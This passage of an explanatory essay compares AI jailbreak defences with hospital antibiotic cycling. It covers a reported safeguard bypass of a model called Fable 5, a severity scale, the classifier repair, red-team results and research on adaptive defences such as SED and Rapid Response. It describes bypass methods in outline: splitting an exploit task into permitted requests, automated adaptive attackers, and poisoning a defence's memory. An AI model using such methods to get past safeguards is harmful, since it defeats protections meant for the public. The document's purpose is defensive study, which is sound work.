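Anthropic argued from the first day that the bypass was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the bypass as essentially a request to find and fix flaws in a particular piece of software. Anthropic later tried the same tasks on weaker models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also reports that the US government's AI testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after the repair.

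The government's letter cited national security but gave no details, so its reasoning is hard to assess. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a newsletter essay, partly defends the decision on the grounds that the administration was acting on urgent information from a company it trusted. It adds that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had more reason to play the problem down than to exaggerate it, and that the restrictions lasted less than three weeks. The essay is more critical of Amazon's security team, saying their example suggested they didn't know much about what AI models could already do in cybersecurity.

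Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that these particular answers gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the technique is harmless. Fable 5 is dangerous because it can find flaws that other models can't, and the technique might have worked on software with such flaws too. Anthropic doesn't describe testing the technique on flaws that only a model as capable as Mythos can find. The exploit code is also a problem for Anthropic's case. Even if this exploit was simple, exploit writing belongs to the high-risk category that Anthropic's classifiers should block.

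But Anthropic is probably right that withdrawing a model over any narrow bypass would stop every leading developer from releasing new models. By December 2025 the UK institute had found a universal jailbreak, which is much worse than a narrow bypass, in every system it had tested.

### A severity scale that depends on other tools

After the recall, Anthropic began drafting its jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so that companies and governments could agree on when a jailbreak requires action. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes: capability gain, breadth, ease of turning it into an attack, and discoverability. The total score sets a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if no quick repair exists, but they can't lower it.

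Capability gain, meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, can override the other three axes. A jailbreak with no gain is level 0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then would have given attackers something they couldn't get from any other tool. The same discovery today would be level 0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

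The Amazon bypass would probably also be level 0 if weaker models really could match everything it produced. That rating would be convenient for Anthropic, which started drafting the scale while arguing that the recall was unjustified. It still makes sense to compare what a jailbreak provides with what other tools provide, because blocking help that anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody.

But the comparison includes other AI models, so one company's release can lower the severity level of jailbreaks of every other company's models. If a developer released a model as capable as Mythos with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of Fable 5 would fall towards level 0 even as the world became more dangerous. In early June Anthropic predicted that other companies could release such models, with fewer protections, within six to twelve months. A safeguard can therefore lose much of its value without anyone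 learning to break it, which has no close parallel in antibiotic resistance.

### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the Amazon report, and it now stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The repair was ready within 18 days, including the time spent reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. By comparison, Sangfor's updates each took a day or less.

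The 99% figure covers one technique. Attackers can alter the technique, and Anthropic doesn't report how well the new classifier handles altered versions. Even a small chance of success adds up over many attempts, so the protection also depends on the leaked answers being vague and on monitoring that detects repeated attempts.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic hasn't published the size of the increase, but even a small one would affect far more legitimate users than attackers. Suppose 100 in every million coding sessions use the reported technique, and the classifier stops 99 of them but wrongly interrupts an extra 1% of the rest. About 10,000 harmless sessions would then switch to the weaker model, or roughly 100 for every attack stopped.

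Whether this is erosion in the third sense depends on the starting point. The weakness was there at release, so the repaired model is better protected than the original. But attackers couldn't use the weakness until somebody found it. Measured by what attackers could actually do, Anthropic's repair roughly restored the protection of 9 June, but with more interruptions for programmers than before.

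### How much of the cost Anthropic won back

In August Anthropic relaxed its biology safeguards. It had released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because developing a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The retrained classifier caused 85% fewer fallbacks, let people ask about symptoms and lab results, and gave doctors more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement included no results from attacks on it.

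This improvement doesn't offset the drawbacks of the July repair, which affected programmers. Anthropic had chosen to block almost all of biology to release the model sooner, not because attackers forced it to. Most of the 85% comes from undoing that choice.

The release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September is better evidence, because it concerns cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the new safeguards blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, and significantly less defensive coding. In Anthropic's internal test with an automated attacker, the two models were about equally robust. Anthropic seems to have more than reversed July's increase in blocking without making the model easier to attack.

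Some of the drop in blocked requests came from changing the rules, though. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, and blocks the search only in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need it. The September rules therefore allowed most of what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do in June, apart from writing the exploit. The change may well be right, since defenders usually gain more than attackers from finding flaws, but the drop overstates how much better the classifiers became at telling the two apart. Fable 5.1 also still blocked more defensive coding than Claude Opus 5, a model with weaker cybersecurity skills.

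### What testers have found since

Outside testers had little success against Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from the model alone. In four sessions it obtained one by splitting the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows and combining Fable 5.1's answers with work by a less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have done about as well without Fable 5.1. If that is wrong, the problem will be hard to fix with classifiers, because each request looked harmless and none revealed the overall goal.

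10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use. Gray Swan, another security firm, ran an automated attacker on 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual use.

Known jailbreaks also seem to be failing more often. 0DIN counted 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, where the recall cut testing short. But Franco found Fable 5.1 easier to attack than Fable 5, while Anthropic found the two about equally robust. Both results could be correct, because Franco changed the attacking model and tested many subjects besides cybersecurity.

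On 30 June Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In September it made a weaker statement, that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. A critical jailbreak would have to be universal, easy to find and easy to use, so a universal jailbreak that took experts months to develop might not count. Trajectory Labs did report that it found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Anthropic opened a new bounty for cybersecurity jailbreaks when Fable 5 returned, but it doesn't appear to have published any results by early December.

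## Hospital trials of rotating antibiotics

Doctors can stop using an antibiotic for a while and hope that bacteria lose their resistance to it, though they can't repair the drug as Anthropic repaired its classifier. By the 1980s some were asking whether hospitals could do this on a schedule, by using one drug for everyone for a few weeks or months, switching to another, and later returning to the first, which is called cycling. The main alternative is mixing, in which different patients get different drugs during the same period.

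Researchers have since compared the two in mathematical models, in a laboratory and in intensive care units. Cycling tends to do slightly worse in the models, but nobody has shown a clear difference in patients.

### Why hospitals hoped it would work

Patients in intensive care are often too ill to wait while a laboratory identifies the bacteria infecting them. Doctors therefore start with a drug that usually works, a practice called empirical treatment. If resistance to that drug is common on the ward, more patients start on a drug that does not treat their infection.

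*Antibiotic Cycling and Antibiotic Mixing* (Beardmore, Peña-Miller and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the physician Michael Niederman asked whether "crop rotation" of antibiotics could solve the problem of resistance. Resistance usually reduces bacteria's fitness, so sensitive bacteria should become more common while a drug is out of use, and the drug should work again when it returns. Bacteria that were adapting to the first drug would have to start adapting again to the second.

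A ward can lose resistance in less time than the 460 generations in the earlier worked example, because patients take their bacteria with them when they leave and new patients may bring in sensitive ones. But this turnover only lowers the ward's resistance towards the level among the people it admits.

### The two-drug model

Most of the theory uses one kind of model. In the version by Uecker and Bonhoeffer (2021), in *Antibiotic treatment protocols revisited*, a ward has two drugs, A and B, and every patient belongs to one of five groups:

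- X: uninfected
- S: infected with bacteria that are sensitive to both drugs
- R_A: infected with bacteria that resist only A
- R_B: infected with bacteria that resist only B
- R_AB: infected with bacteria that resist both

New patients can arrive in any of these groups, and everyone leaves at the same rate, μ. Infected patients infect uninfected ones at a rate that depends on β. Resistance reduces a strain's transmission by a fraction c, which represents its fitness cost. Patients recover on their own at rate γ, or at the faster rate γ + τ if they receive a drug that works on their strain. During treatment, a patient's bacteria can become resistant, or a strain from another patient can replace them.

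Leaving out those last two processes, the number of patients with bacteria that resist only A changes like this:

dR_A/dt = μ·m_A·N + β(1 − c_A)·R_A·X − (μ + γ + f_B·τ)·R_A

Here N is the number of patients on the ward, m_A is the share of new patients who carry this strain, and f_B is the share of infected patients who receive B, with or without A. The first term counts patients who arrive with the strain, the second counts those who catch it on the ward, and the third counts those who leave or recover. The hospital's strategy affects the equation only through f_B:

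| Strategy | Patients on A alone | Patients on B alone | Patients on both | f_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | All, then none | None, then all | None | Alternates between 0 and 1 |
| Mixing | Half | Half | None | 1/2 |
| Combination | None | None | All | 1 |

Combination, the approach that worked for tuberculosis and HIV, therefore treats both single-resistant strains effectively all the time. Only the double-resistant strain escapes it.

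### Why mixing beat cycling in the early models

*Evaluating treatment protocols to prevent antibiotic resistance* (Bonhoeffer, Lipsitch and Levin, 1997) found that cycling always did worse than mixing, which means giving equal shares of patients different drugs at the same time. Giving each patient a combination of drugs was the best strategy in most cases. *Ecological theory suggests that antimicrobial cycling will not reduce antimicrobial resistance* (Bergstrom, Lo and Lipsitch, 2004) compared cycling and mixing in a model of a hospital and also found that mixing did better.

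Rotating and mixing use the same amount of each drug over a full cycle, but at different times. Suppose a strain resistant to A spreads at a rate of 0.1 per day when everyone receives A and declines at the same rate when everyone receives B. A strain resistant to B does the reverse, and two patients carry each strain at the start. Under mixing, growth and decline cancel out, so the ward stays at four resistant infections.

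Under cycling with 30-day periods, the strain resistant to A grows from 2 patients to 40 before the hospital switches to B and the strain falls back. The other strain nearly disappears and then recovers. Over the 60 days the ward averages about 13 resistant infections, more than three times as many as under mixing. A real ward would run out of uninfected patients before the strain reached 40, so the example exaggerates the gap. With 14-day periods the average is 5.4, and cycling gets closer to mixing the faster the hospital switches.

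Bergstrom and colleagues explain the result by considering how bacteria spread from one patient to the next. The next patient is usually on the same drug under cycling, whereas under mixing they may well be on a different one. Cycling therefore lets a strain that resists the current drug spread through many patients before the switch.

This result surprised the team, which had expected cycling to work in several cases. Clinical trials were already under way, and Bergstrom warned that cycling might harm patients, according to the University of Washington's *Cycling antibiotics ineffective, study shows* (2004). Bergstrom also noted that many hospitals already mix antibiotics without planning to, because doctors prefer different drugs. If so, a hospital that officially adopts mixing may change little.

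### Combination in half a million model hospitals

Researchers don't know the real values of many of the model's parameters, and early studies tried few of the possible values. In *Modeling antibiotic treatment in hospitals*, Tepekule, Uecker and colleagues (2017) therefore drew 500,000 random sets of values for 15 parameters. For each set, they simulated 360 days of combination, mixing, cycling with 30-day periods, and each drug alone. They scored each strategy by how many more patients were uninfected over that time than without treatment.

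Combination had the best score in 57% of the sets. It often won by a wide margin, whereas the other strategies usually won narrowly. In the model, two effective drugs cure a patient no faster than one, so faster recovery doesn't explain combination's wins.

Whether combination treatment beat mixing and cycling depended mostly on two parameters. One was the rate at which bacteria sensitive to both drugs became resistant to both during combination treatment. Combination began to do badly when this rate was at least a tenth of the rate at which bacteria became resistant to a single drug. Cross-resistance could make the rate that high.

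The other was the fitness cost of double resistance. When this equalled the sum of the two single costs, combination did best in 62% of cases. It usually failed when the cost was much lower than that sum, because the doubly resistant strain, which combination can't treat, then spread easily. Tepekule and colleagues think both conditions under which combination fails are biologically unlikely.

The 57% depends on the ranges the team drew the parameters from, so it isn't the chance that combining drugs would be best in a real hospital. The model also leaves out side effects and the price of the second drug.

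### How the measure of success changes the ranking

Uecker and Bonhoeffer show that the ranking of the strategies can reverse depending on the outcome measured, even when the parameters stay the same. In one example, combination therapy produced the most uninfected patients over the first year, followed by mixing and then cycling. But the double-resistant strain took longest to reach a tenth of all patients under cycling, followed by mixing and then combination. Strains that resist only one drug compete with the double-resistant strain for patients. Cycling leaves more of these competitors alive, which can slow the double-resistant strain's spread.

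The ranking can also depend on whether the model includes the double-resistant group. Bergstrom's team left it out because they were studying the period before such a strain appears. In another of Uecker and Bonhoeffer's examples, combination therapy ranked first when the model left this group out and last when it was included.

A hospital that treated nobody would score well on any measure based only on delaying resistance, so Uecker and Bonhoeffer would rather judge strategies mainly by how many patients recover. In *Comparing optimization criteria in antibiotic allocation protocols*, Jamieson-Lane, Friedrich and Blasius (2022) found that strategies chosen to delay resistance to several drugs often left patients worse off than the resistance itself would have.

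Beardmore and colleagues dispute that theory favours mixing. They argue that earlier models were biased towards it because they gave the two drugs identical properties. Suppose instead that 90% of infections resist drug A and 10% resist drug B. Under mixing, half of all patients get a drug that works, but if everyone gets B, 90% do.

If resistance to B later overtakes resistance to A, the hospital should switch to A. Beardmore's team calls this reactive cycling, because the hospital times each switch by measured resistance. On a fixed schedule, doctors could have to use A just when it is failing most patients.

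The team also argues that, in models like these, cycling produces at least as wide a range of results as mixing. For any mixing plan that isn't the best possible one, some cycling schedule does better and another does worse. This is a weaker defence of cycling than it sounds, because the proof puts no limit on how often hospitals switch drugs. Very fast cycling is nearly the same as mixing, and no hospital could change its standard drug every day.

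### Wells in place of patients

In *Comparing treatment strategies to reduce antibiotic resistance*, Angst, Tepekule and colleagues (2021) tested the strategies on real bacteria. They divided a plastic plate into four "hospitals" of 94 small wells each, with each well representing a patient. Wells for uninfected patients held only growth medium, while those for infected patients also held *E. coli*. The team used a strain that mutates about 100 times as fast as normal so that resistance could arise in such small populations.

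Every day a robot moved a little liquid from each well to a new plate containing the next day's drugs. It replaced a fifth of the wells, chosen at random, to simulate patients being discharged and new ones admitted. To simulate infection, it also took a drop from 30% of the wells and added each drop to another well chosen at random.

The team compared six arms: no treatment, streptomycin alone, nalidixic acid alone, both together, cycling between them every two days, and mixing. They ran all six with three kinds of new patients:

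| Resistance among new patients | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Combination cleared the infections; cycling and mixing did about equally well, and better than either drug alone |
| 11% resistant to each drug | Combination still did best |
| The same, plus 5% resistant to both | Combination did no better than cycling or mixing, and double resistance became common in all treated arms |

Combining the drugs was therefore good at preventing resistance to both, but couldn't control that resistance once patients brought it in. The combination still prevented double resistance when the team halved the dose of each drug, so a larger total dose wasn't the only reason it worked.

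The experiment probably made combining antibiotics look somewhat better than it would in a hospital. The bacteria couldn't pass resistance to one another on plasmids, as bacteria in hospitals often can. Double resistance also didn't take hold in any arm when no patient arrived with resistance, perhaps because some of the mutations harmed the bacteria when they occurred together.

The similar results for cycling and mixing are weaker evidence about hospitals. The average "patient" stayed five days, so the two-day schedule usually changed the drug during a stay. In the mixing arm, the robot randomly assigned each well a new drug every day. Both arms therefore changed drugs often, unlike a hospital that uses the same drug for weeks.

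### The European trial

Between 2011 and 2014, a trial compared cycling and mixing in eight intensive care units in Belgium, France, Germany, Portugal and Slovenia. *Antibiotic rotation strategies to reduce antimicrobial resistance in Gram-negative bacteria* (van Duijn and Bonten, 2014) describes the trial's plan. Gram-negative bacteria are a broad group that includes *E. coli* and causes many hospital infections.

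Each unit began with four months of normal care. It then used one strategy for nine months, returned to normal care for a month, and used the other strategy for another nine months. The order of the two strategies was random. This crossover design lets researchers compare each unit with itself, so a unit with unusually ill patients doesn't distort the result.

During cycling, the unit's preferred drug changed every six weeks, and during mixing it changed with each new course of treatment. Both strategies used newer cephalosporins, carbapenems, and the combination drug piperacillin-tazobactam. Doctors could choose another drug whenever they thought a patient needed it.

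Staff swabbed the throat and perineum of every patient on the unit once a month. The main outcome was the share of patients carrying resistant Gram-negative bacteria. The trial found no statistically significant difference between cycling and mixing.

Similar averages across whole units could hide a difference in individual risk. To check for this, van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing*, used data from seven of the eight units to track patients whose first test had shown no resistant bacteria. During cycling, 62 of 855 patients (7.3%) later acquired them, compared with 39 of 758 (5.1%) during mixing.

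After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds were 38% lower under mixing, with a 95% confidence interval from 62% lower to no difference. van Duijn and colleagues conclude that the risk didn't differ significantly. But the interval is also consistent with a large benefit from mixing, so it isn't good evidence that the two strategies are equal. However, staff tested fewer patients during mixing, so they could have missed some resistant bacteria, making mixing look better than it was.

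An earlier study in Barcelona, *Evaluation of a Mixing versus a Cycling Strategy of Antibiotic Use* (Cobos-Trigueros, Solé and colleagues, 2016), followed 969 patients in an eight-bed unit that alternated between the two strategies. Excluding one outbreak, 19.3% of patients acquired resistant or potentially resistant microbes during mixing and 15.4% during cycling. The difference was again not significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the later study's. Both differences are small and could easily be due to chance.

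### Pooling the studies

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Antibiotic‐Cycling Strategy on Antibiotic‐Resistant Bacterial Infections or Colonization*, combined 12 studies from intensive care units, covering 160,129 patient-days. A risk ratio below 1 means that patients had fewer resistant infections, or carried resistant bacteria less often, under cycling:

| Cycling compared with | Studies | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
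|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prescribing | 8 | 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.97 |
| Mixing | 4 | 1.04 | 0.81 to 1.34 |
| Either | 12 | 0.82 | 0.66 to 1.04 |

Cycling appears to work better than ordinary prescribing, but the evidence is relatively weak because ten of the 12 studies compared a unit before and after a change of policy. Hospitals are more likely to try cycling when resistance is unusually high, and an unusually high rate tends to fall whatever the hospital does. Staff may also wash their hands more carefully when they know that researchers are counting resistant infections. These problems affect the comparison between cycling and mixing less, and the estimated difference between those two is close to zero.

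An earlier meta-analysis, *Cycling Empirical Antibiotic Therapy in Hospitals* (Abel zur Wiesch, Kouyos and colleagues, 2014), found that cycling reduced resistant infections or carriage from 27 to 20 cases per 1,000 patient-days. Li and colleagues suggest that its results differ from theirs partly because it included newborns and patients with blood diseases, whom they left out.

Single hospitals have had very different results. *The Ecology of Antibiotic Use in the ICU* describes two units that alternated cefepime, a cephalosporin, with another group of drugs every four months. Resistance rose during the cefepime periods and returned to its earlier level during the others, so it was unchanged after 16 months. The choice of drug may have mattered more than the rotation. *Effects of Antibiotic Cycling Policy on Incidence of Healthcare-Associated MRSA* reports that cases of MRSA, a resistant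 form of *Staphylococcus aureus*, increased at another hospital during cycling and fell when the hospital went back to its standard policy.

By 2017 the clinical data on cycling and mixing antibiotics covered nearly four million patient-days, and Beardmore and colleagues judged them too variable to call either strategy a success. They also cite an analysis of over 3.5 million patient-days in 42 hospitals that found no significant link between the diversity of antibiotics a hospital used and the share of its bacteria that were resistant.

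Beardmore's team thinks theory predicts inconclusive trials. A trial usually compares one cycling schedule with one way of mixing, and if the two strategies' ranges of possible results overlap, either could win. That may be right, but the trials would also look inconclusive if mixing were slightly better everywhere and the studies were too small or messy to detect it.

### When rotation could work

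Cycling can't restore a drug's effectiveness unless resistance falls while the drug is out of use. Blanquart notes that nearly all models assume resistant bacteria survive or spread less well than susceptible ones when the drug is absent. Some resistant bacteria have little or no such disadvantage. Even when they do, the drug may not be withdrawn for long enough, or new patients may keep bringing the resistant strain back into the hospital.

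Resistance also has to stay low after the drug returns, which is harder than it was the first time. In the earlier worked example, resistance took 138 generations to reach half the population. If a rest from the drug reduced it only to 1%, it would reach half again 46 generations after the drug returned.

Rotation should work better if bacteria that resist one drug are still sensitive to the next. The three kinds of drug in the European trial all belong to one large family, the beta-lactams. van Duijn and Bonten recognised that drugs with different mechanisms might have shown a larger effect, but resistance had left European hospitals with few other choices for empirical treatment. If one plasmid carries resistance to two drugs in a rotation, using the second also helps preserve resistance to the first.

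Switching antibiotics in response to measured resistance looks more promising than switching on a schedule. In *Informed Switching Strongly Decreases the Prevalence of Antibiotic Resistance in Hospital Wards*, Kouyos, Abel zur Wiesch and Bonhoeffer (2011) found that informed switching did better than both scheduled cycling and mixing in most of their simulations, even though the model hospital tested only a small share of its patients. When Tepekule's team added a similar strategy to their comparison, it also did better than scheduled cycling and mixing, though combination therapy remained the best overall.

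In at least one real case, a hospital where resistance to gentamicin and tobramycin was high restricted both and used more amikacin, a related drug, then brought gentamicin back once it worked again. Li and colleagues left this study out of their meta-analysis because the hospital hadn't followed a fixed schedule.

The trials could also have missed a modest benefit. The European trial was designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of ten percentage points, for example from 55% of patients carrying resistant bacteria to 45%. The plan assumed about 1,080 swabbed patients for each strategy. Because patients on the same unit infect one another, those 1,080 would provide about as much information as 460 unrelated patients, under the plan's assumptions. The trial would have had about a one in three chance of detecting a difference of five points. Raising that chance to 80% would have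 required about 28 units of the same size.

Doctors also make the strategies more alike when they depart from the schedule. In Barcelona, only 65% to 78% of patients who received one of the study's types of antibiotic got the one scheduled at the time, depending on which type it was.

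## Retraining and rotating AI defences

AI developers can rotate defences as hospitals rotate antibiotics, but they can also retrain a defence on the attacks that beat it. Researchers have automated retraining in several ways, with fairly good results. There is far less evidence for rotation. Its main appeal in medicine is that resistance may fade while a drug is out of use, and this has no clear equivalent for jailbreaks.

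### Fixed defences against attackers who adapt

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) reports the main recent test of both fixed and learning defences. The team, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, first tested the fixed defences by running two automated attack programs, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, against an agent (a model that can use tools and carry out tasks) built on DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model. Both programs revise their prompts in response to the agent's replies, up to a set number of queries for each harmful request.

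The AutoDAN-Turbo attack succeeded on 98% of requests without a defence. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, reduced that only to 97.9%. SafeHarbor, which looks up safety rules in a stored library, reduced it to 93.4%. The X-Teaming attack succeeded on 50% of requests without a defence, 39.9% with Llama Guard 3 and 35.2% with SafeHarbor.

Llama Guard 3 did much better against attacks that stay the same. It cut the success rate of undisguised harmful requests from 25.9% to 2.8%, and of prewritten jailbreaks from 25.6% to 8.2%. But in a run of 100 requests against AutoDAN-Turbo, it only raised the median number of rounds the program needed from three to four.

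The classifier had its weaknesses before the attack began, so these failures aren't erosion. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) had already found that defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection more generally tend to fail once attackers adapt to them.

### A defence that writes its own rules

The team's own defence, called SED, adds written rules to the model's instructions without changing its parameters. After each task, a judge, which is the same model as the agent but called separately, reads the full record of what the user asked and what the agent did. If the judge finds that the agent did something harmful, the system stores the record and writes up to three rules from it. Each rule describes when it applies, what to look for and how to respond.

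The system then groups related rules under a more general one, which may also cover variants that nobody has tried yet. When a new request arrives, the system adds the three most relevant rules, and the general rules above them, to the agent's instructions.

SED learns only from attacks that succeed, so the first attacker with a new method gets through and only later requests benefit. Even so, it did better against adaptive attacks than any of the four fixed defences in the full comparison:

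| Model | Attack | No defence | Best fixed defence | SED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

The advantage is very large for DeepSeek, which was the easiest of the three models to attack. In the last three rows it is less than four percentage points, and some of that could be due to chance. SED also left a lot of misuse unblocked in tests of agents doing office and coding work. Malicious users of the DeepSeek agents succeeded 83% to 97% of the time without a defence and 22% to 31% of the time with SED.

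General rules helped the DeepSeek agent more than stored examples of successful attacks did. When the agent had only the examples, AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell to 42.3%. Turning the examples into rules lowered it to 28.1%, and grouping the rules lowered it to 17.8%.

Most of SED's protection came from the rules it learned early. In one run of X-Teaming against GLM-5.2, the attacker succeeded on 23.4% of requests without a defence, 13.4% when the team stopped SED from learning after the first 100 requests, and 9.4% when SED kept learning. The early rules therefore cut the success rate by ten percentage points, and continued learning cut it by another four. A longer test might give a different split, because attackers would have more time to find what the early rules miss.

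The attackers in these tests could respond to the updated defence, which makes the results more convincing than most in this field. But they saw only the agent's replies and had a limited number of queries. Someone who knew how SED works might look for requests that get past both the agent and the judge. That may not be hard when both are the same model, and SED would learn nothing from such an attack. (A separate grader scored the experiments, so the judge's mistakes didn't inflate the results.) Attackers might also try to plant false lessons in the memory. Le and colleagues note that other researchers have done this to agents that learn from experience. SED has no staff review like Sangfor's to catch false lessons.

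### What the rules cost harmless users

To measure false positives, the team took 14 rules that SED had written after 11 harmful episodes and applied them to harmless tasks from AgentHarm, a test of multi-step misuse. Refusals rose from 0% to 5.1%, and the agent's average score on the tasks fell from 66.9% to 64.7%. On 250 harmless prompts from another test, refusals rose from 2.4% to 4%.

Ordinary users would probably see a refusal rate below 5.1%, because many of the AgentHarm tasks resemble harmful ones. Still, 5.1% is about fifty times the false positive rate the Berkeley team used for its detector.

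When SED kept learning during the harmless tasks, the score dropped further, to 63.1%. Some of those tasks had a legitimate goal but included a step that would be harmful on its own, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge marked them as harmful, SED wrote rules against them, and the rules then blocked similar tasks. The Berkeley detector had the same weakness when it retrained on its own labels.

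Le and colleagues acknowledge that overly strict rules could accumulate. If attackers keep finding new methods, and the developer responds to each with a rule that also blocks some harmless work, the model becomes less and less useful for the same protection. That would be erosion in the third sense, and Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 was a step in that direction. The experiments are too short to show whether refusals would keep rising or level off once the rules covered most kinds of attack.

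SED needs little extra computing. On coding tasks, the agent used less computing with SED than with no defence, because it refused harmful tasks early instead of carrying them out. Two of the fixed defences roughly quadrupled the amount of text the models had to process. SED's saving would mostly disappear in ordinary traffic, where few tasks are harmful. The saving also doesn't account for the computing used by the judge, which has to read every finished task.

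### Other defences that learn from attacks

SED belongs to a line of work that began a few years earlier. The other studies report lower attack success, but none of their main results come from tests in which attackers could respond to the finished defence.

In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues made the early case for learning from a handful of attacks. Attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release, so the team proposed watching for new jailbreaks and quickly blocking whole families of them. In the team's most effective method, a language model tries 1,000 times to write variations on each type of jailbreak, and the developer trains an input classifier on the results.

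The team tried this with six automated attack methods, training the classifier on one successful example of each. Attack success fell by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on altered versions that the classifier hadn't seen. When the classifier trained without the variations, attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% when it trained with them.

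But the researchers had chosen the altered versions in advance. The 93.6% therefore measures how well the classifier handles an unfamiliar change, and is only weak evidence of how long it would last against someone who keeps making changes. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know about the method may find ways to exploit it.

They also point out that a fast response works best when no single failure does much damage. If an attacker needs a long series of answers, the developer may be able to block the jailbreak before the attacker has finished. If one answer is enough to cause great harm, the developer learns from it too late. SED has the same limitation.

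*Test-Time Immunization* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) retrains the model itself while people are using it. A small detector checks the model's internal activations for signs that an answer is harmful. When it finds a jailbreak, the system pairs the prompt with a refusal and immediately trains the model's last layers on the pair. It also trains on ordinary questions so that the model doesn't start refusing everything.

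One image-based attack succeeded every time against three unprotected models. When this method protected them, the attack succeeded less than 2% of the time over the whole test and never in the second half. The models needed fewer than ten examples to learn to refuse it. However, the attacks came from fixed collections, so they didn't change as the models did.

The protection was also narrow. A model trained to refuse only that attack still complied with a second image-based attack 84.3% of the time, down from 99.8%. Training on the second attack, however, gave complete protection against the first. Developers can't assume that a fix for one jailbreak will help against another, even when the two look related.

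All these defences depend on someone else to supply the attacks. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) instead train attackers and defenders against each other. For jailbreaks, the Amazon team trained four attackers to rewrite harmful prompts and four guards to detect them. Every 50 rounds, the system replaced a weak performer with a randomly altered version or a cross between two survivors. The method applies mutation and selection, borrowed from biology, to both sides.

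On a standard test, the best guard cut jailbreak success from 36% to 4.6%, while WildGuard, an existing classifier of the same size, cut it to 8.9%. The best guard refused 3.8% of safe prompts, slightly fewer than WildGuard. The attackers could respond to the guards during training, but the team froze the best guard before testing it on a fixed set of prompts, so the 4.6% doesn't measure how well it would work against attackers who kept learning.

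The trained attackers also got better at beating WildGuard, a guard they hadn't trained with. Their success rate against it rose from 12.4% to 27.8%, while the same prompts beat the new guard 9.3% of the time. A developer that trains attackers this way has to keep them secure, because they would be useful to someone attacking another company's model.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from training against an opponent that adapts. Pahwa's team tested this only on a related task, spotting security flaws in code. On unfamiliar programs, the reviewer scored 64.8% after training against adapting attackers and 60.8% after training against one that stayed the same. Ordinary training gave 59.3%, and guessing would give 50%. The same may hold for jailbreaks, but the team didn't test that.

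*DARWIN* (2026) describes a similar guard, trained against an attacker that disguises harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. This should make it harder for the guard to do well by blocking anything that looks disguised, which is one way a learning defence could end up refusing too much.

### Why a saved jailbreak doesn't fade

Resting a drug can work only because resistant bacteria are less fit than susceptible ones when the drug is absent. A saved jailbreak has no such disadvantage while a defence is rested, so s in the selection equation is zero and selection does not remove the jailbreak.

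Suppose a developer has four classifiers and uses each for a month in turn. An attacker finds a way past the first one in January. When that classifier returns in May, the jailbreak should work as well as before, unless the developer has changed the classifier or the model behind it. *FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024) makes the same general point, that an attack stays effective while its target stays the same.

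A rotation schedule could still slow attackers down. They can't practise on a classifier that isn't in service, so finding a way past it may take more months. However, an attacker who already has a jailbreak only has to wait until the classifier it works on returns to service. The developer could retrain the classifier during its three months of rest, but then the protection would come from the retraining, which could provide the same protection without rotation.

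### The evidence on random defences

Few studies seem to have tested rotation on language models. Those that report results mostly change something at random for every request, which is closer to mixing than to cycling.

In *Jailbreaker in Jail*, an early example, Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023) sent each question to eight chatbots, removed harmful answers and refusals, and picked at random from what was left. They report that attack success fell from 37.5% to 0%. However, they used only four attack prompts, and the 37.5% is the success rate of the best one, which worked on three of the eight chatbots. The filter probably explains the whole result, because it removed the harmful answers before the random choice.

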